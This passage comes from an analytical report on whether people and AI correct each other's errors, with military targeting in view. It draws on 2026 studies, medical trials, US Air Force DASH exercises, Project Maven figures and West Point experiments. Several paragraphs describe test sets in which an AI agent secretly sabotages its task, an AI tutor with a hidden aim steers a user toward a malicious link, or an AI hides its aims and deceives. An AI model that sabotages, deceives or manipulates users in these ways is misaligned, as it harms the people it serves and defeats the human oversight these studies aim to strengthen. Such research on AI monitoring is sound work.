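The people were right and the model wrong on 8.9 per cent of questions. A router that always picked the right answer when either side had it would therefore have scored 68.9 + 8.9 = 77.8 per cent. The actual rules gained 0.4 of those 8.9 points. Both sides were wrong on the remaining 22.2 per cent, which implies an error correlation of about 0.29 by the joint-error formula. Some of that overlap may come from the workers' use of AI tools, which the instructions allowed as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively.

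Xu and colleagues had calibrated the model's confidence first, so overconfidence doesn't fully explain why it failed to identify the questions where people could help. A program that was right on 80 per cent of images and reported 80 per cent confidence on every one would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would give no clue about which images to hand to an analyst. Routing needs confidence to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

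On the 306 questions about suspicious AI behaviour, every confidence measure that Xu and colleagues tried had an AUROC of about 0.5, which means it was about as good as chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. In one set, where an AI agent might be secretly sabotaging its task, the model was wrong about 40 per cent of the time and still highly confident. Recalibration can lower all the confidence scores, but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones if both have the same scores.

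Confidence was more informative on the 191 questions where the model was least sure, with an AUROC of 0.81. But even a reliable sign that the model is wrong helps only if the people are right. The test portion contained 122 of these questions, of which the model got 46 right and the people 43. Handing all of them to the people would have corrected 19 of the model's errors and introduced 22 new ones. The questions where the model was least sure were mostly hard for people too. If people were right and the model wrong on 8.9 per cent of the 952 test questions, or about 85, then most of those were questions where the model was more confident.

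*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 3,957 questions, 416 online workers and two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The questions included whether a household robot should carry out a task, whether an AI's message was deceptive, and which statements about a culture were true. People and AI were more evenly matched this time, with panels of three people scoring 62.5 per cent and Sonnet 65.3 per cent. People were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7 per cent of questions, so perfect routing, which sends each question to whichever side would answer it correctly, would have scored 78.0 per cent.

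People also made better partners for a model than another model did. People's errors had a correlation of 0.41 with a model's errors, while the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.60 with each other. On seven of the eight test sets, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although Gemini was slightly more accurate than people overall. This agrees with the image studies, in which a second network added little to the first.

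Routing in practice again achieved little of the possible gain. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of test set, confidence measure, calibration method and human-model pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each after seeing the results, routing averaged 0.3 points below the better single source. The one modest success was over all 3,163 test questions, where the best rule for combining Sonnet with people who had seen no advice scored 68.0 per cent, against 67.0 for Sonnet alone. Perfect routing would have scored 79.1, so the rule achieved less than a tenth of the possible gain.

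One of the confidence measures was how often a model gave the same answer in five attempts. On 39 questions about dangerous household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times while the people were right, and the rule kept Sonnet's answer. Repetition measures how consistent a model is, and a model can be consistently wrong. If an image classifier labels a tractor as a launcher five times in a row, the four repeats add no evidence that it is a launcher.

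Another option is to route questions by type. Xu and colleagues had noticed that when an AI tutor was pursuing a hidden aim, people were better at spotting manipulation, such as steering a student into finding a researcher's email address, while the model was better at spotting technical threats, such as disguised links. Shi and colleagues wrote patterns like these into instructions for another model, GPT-5.4-mini, which read each question and chose who should answer. This scored about one point below AI alone, a difference that could easily be chance. The patterns from the earlier questions did not carry over to the new ones. Similarly, if a military staff decided from experience in one theatre that people should check vehicles under nets and software should check the rest, that division might not work in the next theatre.

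### What advice does to the person who receives it

Routing uses answers that people and models have already given. In targeting, a person more often sees the software's suggestion before deciding, so the suggestion can change the person's answer.

Xu and colleagues tested this on the questions where the model was least confident. A new group of 46 workers saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, slightly above the model's 37.7. The accuracy of majority answers rose much less, from 35.2 to 38.5 per cent.

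When the model was right, individual accuracy rose by 17.4 points, from 43.5 to 60.9 per cent. When it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, from 19.3 to 24.6 per cent, which could be chance. After weighting the two groups of questions by size, about two thirds of the individual gain came from those the model had right. Participants adopted the model's suggestion 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but not much.

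The advice helped most when people could easily check it, as when a suggested answer could direct a reader to the right passage of a long story. It did harm on tedious problems, which a careful person could solve alone but where a plausible suggestion let people skip the work.

In a second method, the model split each question into about nine smaller ones, and a person answered those on which the model had low confidence. This helped with questions that require several separate facts, but all 17 final answers to the test questions about suspicious AI behaviour were wrong. One of these questions was about a conversation in which an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while discussing gardening. The model split it into ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Targeting software could fail similarly if it had an analyst confirm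 a vehicle's length, position and markings, but nobody had to judge whether the vehicle was a lawful target.

Shi and colleagues found a larger problem with advice. They showed people up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and without the model's confidence, to discourage them from taking its top answer. On questions Sonnet got wrong on its own, the panels' accuracy fell from 36.7 per cent without advice to 20.6 per cent with it. An improved version of the question-splitting method, using Gemini, lowered accuracy on questions Gemini got wrong from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. On questions the models got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points in the Sonnet test and 11.5 in the Gemini test.

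With Gemini's help, overall accuracy rose from 62.5 to 64.5 per cent. But the share of questions on which people could correct Gemini fell from 13.2 to about 8 per cent, as would be expected if people copied its answers.

The questions about household robots most closely resemble the decision to approve a strike, because accepting a dangerous plan is worse than refusing a harmless one. When the plans were detailed, people without advice rejected 89.7 per cent of the dangerous ones. With advice, they rejected 84.9 or 81.2 per cent, depending on the method, though they also accepted more of the safe plans. If the dangerous plans had been wrong targets, the share approved would have risen from about 10 per cent to 15 or 19 per cent.

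Hiding the model's ranking wasn't enough to prevent this. In the set about lying AI, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but the right answer was also listed, people who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11 per cent of the time. The explanation with each candidate may have been persuasive enough without a ranking.

These comparisons call for caution. Shi and colleagues collected data from the groups with and without advice in separate studies and can't show that they assigned participants at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. On two test sets, the researchers decided whether a model was right using answers from versions with web access, but the models that gave advice had no web access, so some of their advice was worse than those answers.

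Experiments at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School are better suited to showing cause and effect. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave people reasoning puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Participants could consult an AI assistant, and the researchers used hidden instructions to randomise whether it gave right or wrong answers. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026), an opinion piece in Stanford's student newspaper, reports that users followed the assistant about three quarters of the time when it was wrong. Users also reported more confidence in their answers, even after it had misled them. Some would probably have made the same mistake alone, since the puzzles are designed to tempt people into it.

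Gupta reports that a 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that users would follow a wrong assistant instead of overriding it. For example, someone who follows wrong advice 75 per cent of the time has odds of three to one. Tripling those odds gives nine to one, or 90 per cent, so the share of wrong advice that this person overrides falls from 25 to 10 per cent. The exact figures for a targeting cell would differ, but 30 seconds per case is a plausible limit for one that handles hundreds of proposals a day.

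AI can also show people the evidence it has found without its verdict, which leaves more of the judgement to them. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues in which people scored 80.6 per cent, AI 87.7 per cent and the combination 89.3 per cent. Shi and colleagues add that people in that study relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw only the evidence. In targeting, this would mean showing an analyst the images and intercepts before, or instead of, a score.

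### Doctors who answered first

The seven medical studies that supplied the error correlations in the last section also recorded the final decisions the doctors made after seeing the software's answer. In the table, an override means the doctor disagreed with the software and kept their own answer.

| Task | Doctors first | Software | Doctors after advice | Correct overrides | Mistaken overrides |
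| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Growths in the bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

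Advice improved the doctors' accuracy in all seven, but doctors with advice were more accurate than both unaided doctors and the software alone in only three. In those three, the unaided doctors were slightly more accurate than the software. In the other four, the software was more accurate, and the doctors would have done best if they had always accepted its answer. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern across their 106 experiments.

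In the four failures, the doctors resisted most of the bad advice but lost more by rejecting good advice, which looks more like algorithm aversion than automation bias. Across those four studies, the software was wrong in 1,188 cases where the doctor's first answer was right, and the doctor kept the right answer in 86 per cent of them. The software was right in 2,016 cases where the doctor's first answer was wrong, and the doctor kept the wrong answer in 66 per cent of those. These counts come from Campagner and colleagues, but they don't seem to fit the explanation Campagner and colleagues suggest, a "dominance trap" in which people stop correcting software that is much better than they are.

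The study of bowel growths, by contrast, found a net gain of about three points. Doctors gave up 36 per cent of their right answers when the software disagreed, a clear sign of automation bias, but they also accepted 77 per cent of its valid corrections. So complementarity is possible despite some automation bias.

Online workers who saw the advice before answering tended to follow it, while in most of the failed medical comparisons the doctors stuck to their first answer. The order of advice and answer could explain the difference, because people may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have already given. But the doctors were also experts, and all four failures involved simulated software, so the order may not be the cause. If the order does matter, asking analysts to record their own identification before seeing the software's label would lead them to correct more of its mistakes, but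 also to reject more correct labels and so miss more targets.

### What carries over to targeting

The finding most likely to carry over to military targeting is that people and machines don't automatically correct each other's mistakes just because they make different ones. In both 2026 studies, people knew things that the model didn't, but neither the routing rules nor the people who saw advice made much use of that knowledge. Military work doesn't obviously make this problem easier. Workers in the main part of Xu and colleagues' study averaged about three minutes per question, as long as Airwars' fictional analyst had to review a man's file.

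It is harder to say how the stakes would change the results. An online worker loses little by accepting a bad answer. An analyst who knows that people may die might check more carefully, or might defer to the software because dismissing a real threat could kill soldiers on their own side. Most of the experiments also count every error equally, so two combinations with the same accuracy could differ greatly in how much they harm civilians.

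Training is another difference. Xu and colleagues say that expert participants could produce very different results. Image analysts know their subject and may have used the same software for months, which should help them recognise its typical mistakes. But expertise alone may not be enough, since trained specialists in the medical studies failed to beat the software in four cases out of seven.

Enemy deception would probably make things worse. In the closest comparison, transcripts in which an AI hides its aims, the model's confidence did not indicate when it was wrong. Transcripts are very different from decoy launchers, so the figure itself won't carry over to targeting. But an army that sends only low-confidence cases to its analysts gives the enemy a reason to build decoys that the software confidently mistakes for real targets.

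All these experiments also had an answer key, which researchers used to set thresholds and to count which overrides were right. *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to limit how often an AI's suggestions leave out a right answer that the person already had, and how often they fail to supply one that the person missed. The method adjusts the suggestions over time and makes no assumptions about how people behave, but it needs the true answer after each case. A targeting staff often never gets that answer, especially for the trucks it decided not to strike.

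Staffs could set thresholds using exercises or old cases where the truth is known, but the mix of cases might differ from the mix in real operations. In the sabotage set, 71 of 106 transcripts showed real sabotage. A threshold that works well on that mix could produce mostly false alarms in a town, where most objects are harmless.

The results also depend heavily on which model the researchers tested. On the same set of fact questions, people scored 80.4 per cent, Gemini with web search scored 89.2, and Qwen 3.5 9B, a much smaller model, scored 7.9. With Qwen, it made sense to use the people's answer almost every time, while with Gemini people could add only a few points. GPT-5-mini, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash are not the strongest models now available, and a better model leaves fewer errors for people to correct. On the test set that Xu and colleagues dropped, even a perfect reviewer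 could have added only 1.7 points. Both teams looked for questions with room for improvement, so their results may overstate how much people can add where software already does well. The results may also understate how much people can add to a military classifier in unfamiliar terrain.

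## Military exercises that compare people and machines on the same task

The closest military equivalent of these experiments is a series of US Air Force exercises called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), which began in Las Vegas in April 2025. Air battle managers direct aircraft and other forces from a screen, and much of their work is deciding which forces to send against which targets. In each exercise, several companies and a team of Air Force programmers spend up to two weeks building software for part of this job, and battle managers try it in a simulated fight.

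In DASH-1, the software proposed actions a commander could take within the rules of engagement, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying a unit. In DASH-2, in July 2025, it chose weapons for targets that someone had already identified. In DASH-3, that September, it drew up whole plans, including routes, fuel and supporting forces. So the exercises can show whether people and software catch each other's planning mistakes, but not whether either would notice that a target is really a food depot.

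### What the Air Force has reported

The table gives the published results, including those of two exercises in 2026. "Valid" means that evaluators judged an option workable.

| Exercise | Speed | People alone | Software alone | People with software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Teams with software decided seven times faster | No rate given | Errors "on par" with people's | No rate given |
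| DASH-2, July 2025 | 10 options in 8 seconds, against 3 in 16 minutes | No rate given | Accuracy on par with people's; one company's tool about 70% valid | No rate given |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Under 1 minute, against 19 minutes | 48% valid | Best tool 97% valid | No rate given |
| MASH, May 2026 | Five or six tasks in the time of one | No rate given | No rate given | No rate given |
| DASH, July 2026 | No figure given | No rate given | No rate given | No rate given |

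The last column would show whether people and machines complement each other, but it has no figures. The Air Force presumably has some. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the final demonstrations of DASH-2 compared people alone with people using the software, on both quality and speed, but the accuracy that officials later announced was for the software alone.

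Almost all these numbers come from officers who run the programme, through press releases or interviews. Reporters have added detail, and one from DefenseScoop watched part of DASH-2, but they did not score the options themselves. Officials haven't publicly explained the scoring rules or said how many operators took part. A valid option also isn't necessarily a good one, because a workable plan can still target the wrong building.

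The order of the trials is another problem. In DASH-1, a mixed US and Canadian staff played one scenario without the software and then a similar one with it, so they had already practiced by the time they used it, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. Practice alone is unlikely to make anyone seven times faster, but it could hide a modest rise in mistakes caused by the software. Having half the crews use the software first would have separated the two effects. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, an official release, also reports that the software produced three times as many valid solutions as people, but this is little evidence of how many invalid ones it produced.

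Even the speed figures for DASH-2 are inconsistent. The numbers in the table work out to 0.8 seconds per option for the software and 320 seconds for people, a 400-fold difference. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave a figure of sixteen-fold for the same exercise.

DASH-3 produced the most striking comparison, 97 per cent for machines against 48 per cent for people. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the 97 per cent is for the best of the tools, which came from seven teams. The 48 per cent is for people in general. A fair comparison would set the best tool against the best crew, or the average tool against the average crew.

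Ohlund gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the operators' normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and allowed them an hour. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the winning tool had adjusted every spreadsheet in the briefing material beforehand and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

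So people may do much better than 48 per cent at familiar work, and software may do worse than 97 per cent when nobody has tidied the data. But the result still matters, because on many days in a war people face an unfamiliar problem with too much to read and very little time.

### The plans that would not have worked

Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team behind the exercises, said that some of the DASH-2 software's plans were not viable. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* used the word "hallucinations", which usually refers to things a language model has made up, but General Claude described a more ordinary mistake. The software would match a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target without accounting for clouds, which can keep such a sensor from seeing the target.

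Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) says that subtle errors of this kind are harder to catch than absurd ones and take more expertise to correct. General Claude said a person would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. He did not say whether the battle managers spotted the cloud problem as they worked or evaluators found it afterwards. That is the most important detail missing from the series for judging whether people catch machines' mistakes. If the evaluators found it, the exercise shows only that people can find a machine's mistakes when they have time and the correct answers.

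After DASH-3, Ohlund said his team had observed no hallucinations. Henley's release describes hallucinations as incorrect or irrelevant outputs, but 3 per cent of even the best tool's plans were invalid, so Ohlund presumably meant something narrower, such as invented facts. There may also have been less opportunity for the cloud mistake, because the simulation could not fully include weather and staff announced its effects by hand, for example by declaring an airfield closed.

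The reported mistakes fit the idea that people and software fail for different reasons. In DASH-3, people forgot or misremembered figures from about 20 pages of briefing documents, which software can store without loss. In DASH-2, the software left out the weather, which an experienced planner would normally check. A planner using the DASH-2 software could in principle account for the weather while the software supplied the missile ranges. But these are anecdotes from two exercises with different tasks, and no published figure shows how often people and software corrected each other.

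DefenseScoop's interviews suggest one reason why people might not catch a machine's mistakes. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger said that when something needs investigating, he thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft, though a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. Software that proposes the satellite gives him another option. But he also said that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems, which would make it hard for him to tell if the satellite was the wrong choice. Users may often be least able to check the software's most useful suggestions, because these involve systems they know less well.

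The number of solutions makes checking even harder. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A person reading them all in an hour would have about 0.6 seconds for each. In practice, the software ranks the solutions and people look at the top few, so the validity of those few matters far more than the average validity of all 6,000, but officials have published neither figure in full.

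A reviewer can be strict with plans because losing a few good ones does almost no harm. Suppose software offers ten plans, three of them invalid, and a reviewer rejects two invalid plans and two good ones. Five good plans and one invalid plan remain, and the chance of picking an invalid plan at random has fallen from 30 per cent to about 17. But a reviewer who wrongly rejected two real rocket launchers on a target list would let them escape, so a good result for reviewers in DASH wouldn't carry over directly to approving targets.

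The only error rate from DASH-2 is for one company's tool, where about 70 per cent of recommendations were valid. Ohlund said that a single fix would have raised that share to more than 90 per cent, so roughly two thirds of the tool's mistakes had the same cause. A battle manager could have caught most of the mistakes by knowing about the fault, but might otherwise have missed them all.

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three functions in an exercise called MASH, in which the output of one company's tool fed into the next. Mistakes can build up along such a chain, as they can over a series of images. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and now completed five or six in that time with the tool. About ten minutes per task is enough for some real checking. Ohlund told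 DefenseScoop that analysis was still going on and described early trends only in speed and the number of options (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

The latest exercise, in July 2026, had a mixed Air Force and Space Force crew, and the rules of engagement changed partway through. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes software that measured runs with and without the companies' tools and showed operators and developers the results immediately. This is better for learning, but it also helps companies tune their products to the test. The organisers' own staff wrote the scenarios, and none of the accounts describes an opposing team trying to deceive the software.

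### Maven's accuracy at recognising objects

The best public figures on target identification are for Project Maven's image recognition, and they are old. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports an accuracy of about 80 per cent for people, vehicles and buildings in drone video, a week into the first combat trials around the end of 2017. In tests that became public in 2024, human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly about 84 per cent of the time, and Maven about 60 per cent.

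*Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book about the project, reports that models' success rates fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The algorithms also had trouble with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. People cope better with such out-of-distribution inputs because they can still recognise a tank without a turret as a wrecked tank. Neither the review nor the 2024 figures include analysts' accuracy on the same jungle or snow images, so the size of their advantage is unknown.

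Developers have had years to improve the models, so the 60 per cent figure can't be taken as Maven's accuracy today. More recent public statements mostly leave out accuracy. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, claims in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that the software tells objects from non-objects "with high accuracy". In Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*, the agency's head says analysts got through 40 per cent more imagery in a year with Maven's help. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, written after US forces had used the system in the war with Iran, gives figures for speed and staffing but no error rate.

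Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the NGA, takes the most confident view. *Sensing the Threat* calls the technology mature and complains that analysts treat it as merely advisory even where models do better than people working alone. The paper gives no accuracy figures to support this, and a general figure wouldn't be enough because, as a footnote shows, some tasks require finer distinctions than others. An analyst often needs to know only that an object is a tank, but someone choosing targets may need to tell a T-72 from a T-90. Labelled images for that are hard to obtain and go out of date as the enemy modifies its equipment. Pierson also finds little doctrine on how staff should use confidence scores.

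### What a useful test would publish

The 84 and 60 per cent figures don't show how much the analysts' mistakes and Maven's overlap. If both figures had come from the same 1,000 images, Maven could have been right on all 160 images the analysts got wrong, or on none of them, without changing either figure.

A useful test would therefore record, for each case, what the analyst answered alone, what the software answered, and what the analyst decided after seeing the software's answer. It would also publish the counts for each condition. The figures below are invented, but they match the two averages.

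| Condition | Both right | Only software wrong | Only analyst wrong | Both wrong | Analyst wrong after advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear desert, 500 images | 350 | 90 | 50 | 10 | 35 |
| Snow, 500 images | 190 | 210 | 10 | 90 | 125 |
| All 1,000 images | 540 | 300 | 60 | 100 | 160 |

The software cuts analysts' mistakes on desert images from 60 to 35 but raises them on snow images from 100 to 125. The total is 160 with or without it, so average accuracy would show no effect. A commander with this table would switch the software off in snow. A full version of the table would also count wrong targets and missed targets separately.

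Counts like these would change which software the military buys. In *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* (2024), Ryseff, an analyst at the research institute RAND, argues that developers tend to train models on the easiest cases, which people already handle well. The paper's example is software that finds roadside bombs. Suppose soldiers find 70 of 100 bombs. A model that finds 60 of those same 70 adds nothing. A model that finds only 20 raises the total to 90 if soldiers would miss all 20. The first model would score higher if the two were tested alone, so Ryseff wants the military to judge models by the skills the combined team needs.

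Some of what such tests need already exists. The 18th Airborne Corps used its exercises as operational tests of Maven, progressing, according to Probasco, from simple simulations to live fire at practice targets. Soldiers can often establish afterwards what a practice target was, which is seldom possible in war. CSIS notes that users of the Maven Smart System confirm the labels that software proposes, so the system could log each acceptance and rejection. The log would record how often people agreed with the software, but someone would still have to determine which of them was right.

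The NGA has also begun to accredit image-recognition models. DefenseScoop (2024) reported a pilot, and ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* describes a more recent 90-day process for validating algorithms. Accreditation could expose a model that fails in snow, but it would not show whether analysts believe the model when it fails. Testing that requires analysts and preferably an opposing team with decoys. There may be fewer people to run such a test. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut its department-wide work on testing major weapons and assessing the risk to civilians.

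## Experiments with cadets and soldiers

The published exercise results don't show how often people accepted or rejected the software's mistakes. Four experiments with military tasks give at least part of the answer. The first tested members of the public, and the other three tested cadets, officer trainees and serving personnel.

### Friend or enemy

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia, Sweden and Japan. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to American cadets and described it in detail.

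A guide showed three features that distinguish the two sides' aircraft: wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, each participant classified ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. Parts of every aircraft were hidden, and in the five harder rounds one of the three features was hidden completely. In most rounds, an adviser offered its own identification after the participant answered, and the participant could then keep or change the answer.

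The researchers varied three things at random, giving eight combinations. They described the adviser as a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested. They also made the advice right or wrong. In a ninth condition, participants received no advice and could not revise their answer.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least background in AI, by which they mean knowledge, familiarity and experience, were slightly averse to the algorithm's advice. People with a little background were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

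If this pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course on AI might make them more likely to over-rely on it. But Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one point in time and did not follow anyone as they learned. There is also little data on real experts, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Those questions made up only a fifth of the background score, and the rest came from familiarity and experience, so a person could score fairly high without understanding much about AI.

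Kahn and colleagues thought officers might do worse than the public because they are under pressure to decide fast, know the limits of their own abilities, and may not understand AI well enough to see its risks. But they thought officers might also do better, because they study military technology and decision-making and expect to use such systems in combat. In May 2025, the researchers invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course at West Point, the US Army's academy, to take the test. The 236 who completed it took a median of 12 minutes and earned bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of the course. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

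The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. The two groups rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias but no less prone to algorithm aversion, and that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups.

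The cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was not. Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a person made almost no difference. The civilians changed their answers about equally often however the adviser was described.

Relying more on an adviser described as well tested is sensible if the description is accurate. In this experiment it wasn't, because the advisers described that way were wrong as often as the others. Outside the experiment, a company could truthfully call an image classifier extensively tested even if every test took place in clear desert weather, and an officer who responded like these cadets would then trust it more in snow too.

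### What the West Point percentages count

Kahn and colleagues' percentages for automation bias and aversion appear to be shares of all easier rounds with AI advice, whether that advice was right or wrong. They cover only the five easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the guide. The paper's totals are close to the expected number of such rounds with AI advice. With 236 cadets, five rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, the expected number is 236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524, and the paper's total is 516. For the civilians, the same calculation gives 1,560, and the paper's total is 1,592.

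Automation bias can occur only when the advice is wrong, so including rounds with correct advice makes it look rarer than it was. About half the advice was wrong, so the cadets received wrong advice in about 258 rounds. They followed it in 20 of those, or 7.8 per cent. The civilians followed wrong advice in 143 of about 796 rounds, or 18 per cent. Kahn and colleagues report nearly the same rates from a statistical model that uses only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for differences such as age and sex.

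| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all easier AI rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The adjusted rates are more useful for judging how well people catch a machine's mistakes. The cadets followed about one in 12 pieces of wrong advice, and the civilians followed more than one in six. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians, do not overlap. But these rates include rounds in which the participant was already wrong and the advice confirmed the mistake. Keeping a wrong answer in those rounds doesn't count as following the advice, so the cadets didn't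 necessarily catch the other 11 of every 12 pieces of wrong advice.

The figures for aversion have a more serious problem. Suppose a cadet identifies an aircraft as an enemy, the algorithm correctly does the same, and the cadet keeps the answer. If the researchers counted every unchanged answer as a rejection, they recorded this cadet as averse to advice the cadet agreed with.

Kahn and colleagues write that they selected cases in which the advice contradicted the cadet's first answer, but their totals are hard to reconcile with that. Cadets received correct AI advice in roughly 258 rounds, and the researchers count 229 of these as aversion. An aircraft is either friendly or hostile, so a cadet can disagree with correct advice only by being wrong. If all 229 were real rejections, the cadets' first answers were wrong almost 90 per cent of the time. Yet they had been right 77 per cent of the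 time in practice, and a coin toss would be right half the time. In most of the 229 rounds, therefore, the cadets probably had the right answer from the start. This is an inference, because the paper's appendix gives the survey questions and sample screens but doesn't explain how the researchers coded each trial.

The share of real rejections can be roughly estimated from how many first answers were wrong. If the cadets were as accurate in these rounds as in practice, about 60 of their 258 first answers were wrong. They changed about 30 of those after the advice, which leaves about 30 real rejections. If the time limit and hidden features meant they were guessing, about 129 first answers were wrong, which leaves about 100 real rejections. Real rejections would then make up between 6 and 19 per cent of all easier AI rounds, instead of 44 per cent. Aversion may still have been more common than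 automation bias, but perhaps only slightly.

The similarity between the two groups' figures, 44.4 and 45.1 per cent, is also less informative than it seems. If nobody had changed an answer, this way of counting would have given about 50 per cent for both groups. Both groups changed few answers, so both figures are just under 50 per cent.

Even a real rejection may not be algorithm aversion, because the AI advice in this experiment was right only half the time. A cadet who was right 77 per cent of the time would have done well to ignore it completely. But the cadets couldn't have known this in advance, and some may have rejected the advice because they distrusted AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer.

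### Why the cadets did better

Many of the civilians were probably guessing, since their practice score was 52 per cent in a task with two possible answers. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by accepting advice, and it is reasonable to do so when the source is supposedly well tested. Part of what the paper counts as automation bias among civilians may therefore be sensible behaviour by people who could not do the task. Most cadets could do it, so they had a reason to keep their own answers.

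If that is the explanation, soldiers would resist wrong advice only on tasks they are good at. A West Point education would do little to help an officer reject wrong advice when judging radar signals for the first time.

Kahn and colleagues' statistical model counts against this explanation. After the model adjusted for practice scores, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 0.4 times the civilians' odds, and practice scores did not predict who followed it. But five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. Someone tossing a coin would get at least three of the five right half the time. Adjusting for practice scores therefore removes only part of any difference in skill between the groups.

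The model also provides no evidence that knowledge of AI protected the cadets. They scored much higher than the civilians on AI background, but in the model that score did not predict who followed wrong advice. However, the model tested for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a curve like the one Horowitz and Kahn found.

The groups differed in other ways too. The cadets were 72 per cent male, compared with 43 per cent of the civilians. The civilians lived in nine countries and took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues argue that recognising an aircraft by its shape does not depend on technological knowledge and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little since then. They also say they can't prove that training caused the cadets' better results. A more direct test would assign some cadets at random to a course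 on the software's typical mistakes and compare them with cadets who had not yet taken it.

Asking officers how much they trust a program is a poor substitute for testing whether they catch its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier surveys by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow in which members of the US military trusted AI in principle but held conservative views about its use and oversight. The West Point cadets were similar. They found AI more exciting than the civilians did but also more dangerous, and slightly more of them disagreed than agreed that it is more accurate than people. The two groups had almost the same overall score for trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), yet the civilians followed wrong advice more than twice as often as the cadets.

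### Shoot or hold fire

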